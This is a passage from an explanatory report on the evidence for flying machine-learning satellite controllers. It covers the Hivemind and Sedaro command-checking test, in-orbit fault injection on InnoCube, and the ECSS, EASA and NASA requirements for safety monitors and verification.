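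The number of commands that Sedaro's software rejected would be more informative. If it rejected none, the test is weak evidence that it can stop a bad command. If it rejected 200, Hivemind depends heavily on it. Shield AI does not give this number or explain how it trained Hivemind for this task. Five of the satellites were virtual, so they could fail only in ways that somebody had programmed. A separate experiment measured usefulness rather than resilience, and found that Sedaro's software increased the rate at which the satellite started contacts over the Iridium network by 8 percentage points.

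SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (November 2026) reported another demonstration of onboard scheduling. Like the Hivemind test, this demonstration concerns the choice of tasks and adds no evidence on learned attitude control.

### Breaking a satellite on purpose

None of the published accounts of these flights describes a deliberately injected fault. The failed docking and the unresponsive wheels happened by chance, so the teams could not choose their severity or repeat them. Measuring a survival share or a distribution of recovery times requires doing both.

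Software between the controller and the wheel can imitate actuator faults in orbit without damaging anything. It can halve each command, which gives the half-torque wheel from the earlier examples, delay or freeze commands, or add an unwanted torque, and it can stop at any time. InnoCube would suit such tests because it can safely tumble with its controller off. At seven manoeuvres per 15-minute session, 300 manoeuvres would take 43 sessions. If the manoeuvres were independent and the satellite recovered every time, the results would suggest a failure rate below 1 per cent for the fault tested.

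Such a test would include the real sensors, delays and disturbances, which no simulator reproduces completely. The fault would still be artificial, because a software multiplier does not reproduce the heat, vibration and extra current draw of a worn wheel. Engineers would also have to prevent the injection software from causing a failure, using a timer that removes the fault if contact with the ground is lost.

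### What standards bodies ask for

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) sets binding requirements for European space projects in its standards and offers guidance in its handbooks, including one on machine learning published in 2024. InnoCube's team took its hazard analysis and its Safety Cage from this handbook, so the satellite is a worked example of the evidence the handbook recommends.

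The analysis is a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace the effects and rank them by severity. For InnoCube, the critical cases included a malfunctioning controller that spins the satellite, wheels that lose power while still holding momentum, and magnetorquers that push the wrong way for a long time. Djebko and colleagues then turned these cases into limits for the cage. An operator can trace each limit back to a hazard without understanding the network. The method can miss failures that the engineers did not list, but a limit on the turning rate also covers unlisted causes of a spin, provided the gyroscope works.

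Aviation regulators ask for more evidence about the network itself. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that the training and test data represent them. It also asks for a quantified bound on how much worse the network may perform on new data, and for tests of its stability under small input changes and adverse conditions. In the terms used here, an applicant has to state X and D and support P with numbers. These numbers depend on checking the simulator against real data. In its standard for models and simulations, NASA asks teams to document how they did this and how uncertain the simulator's results are.

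Of the items requested, InnoCube's team provided a hazard analysis, an independent monitor and a direct comparison between simulator and flight. It has not published a bound on the failure rate, and it lists formal verification of the network as future work. Chapin and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning does not yet offer the level of verification that engineers expect from classical controllers. Both teams justified flying mainly by limiting the harm that a wrong command could do. InnoCube can tumble safely, and Astrobee had a trusted controller to fall back on. A spacecraft without either safeguard would need much stronger evidence about the network before its first flight.
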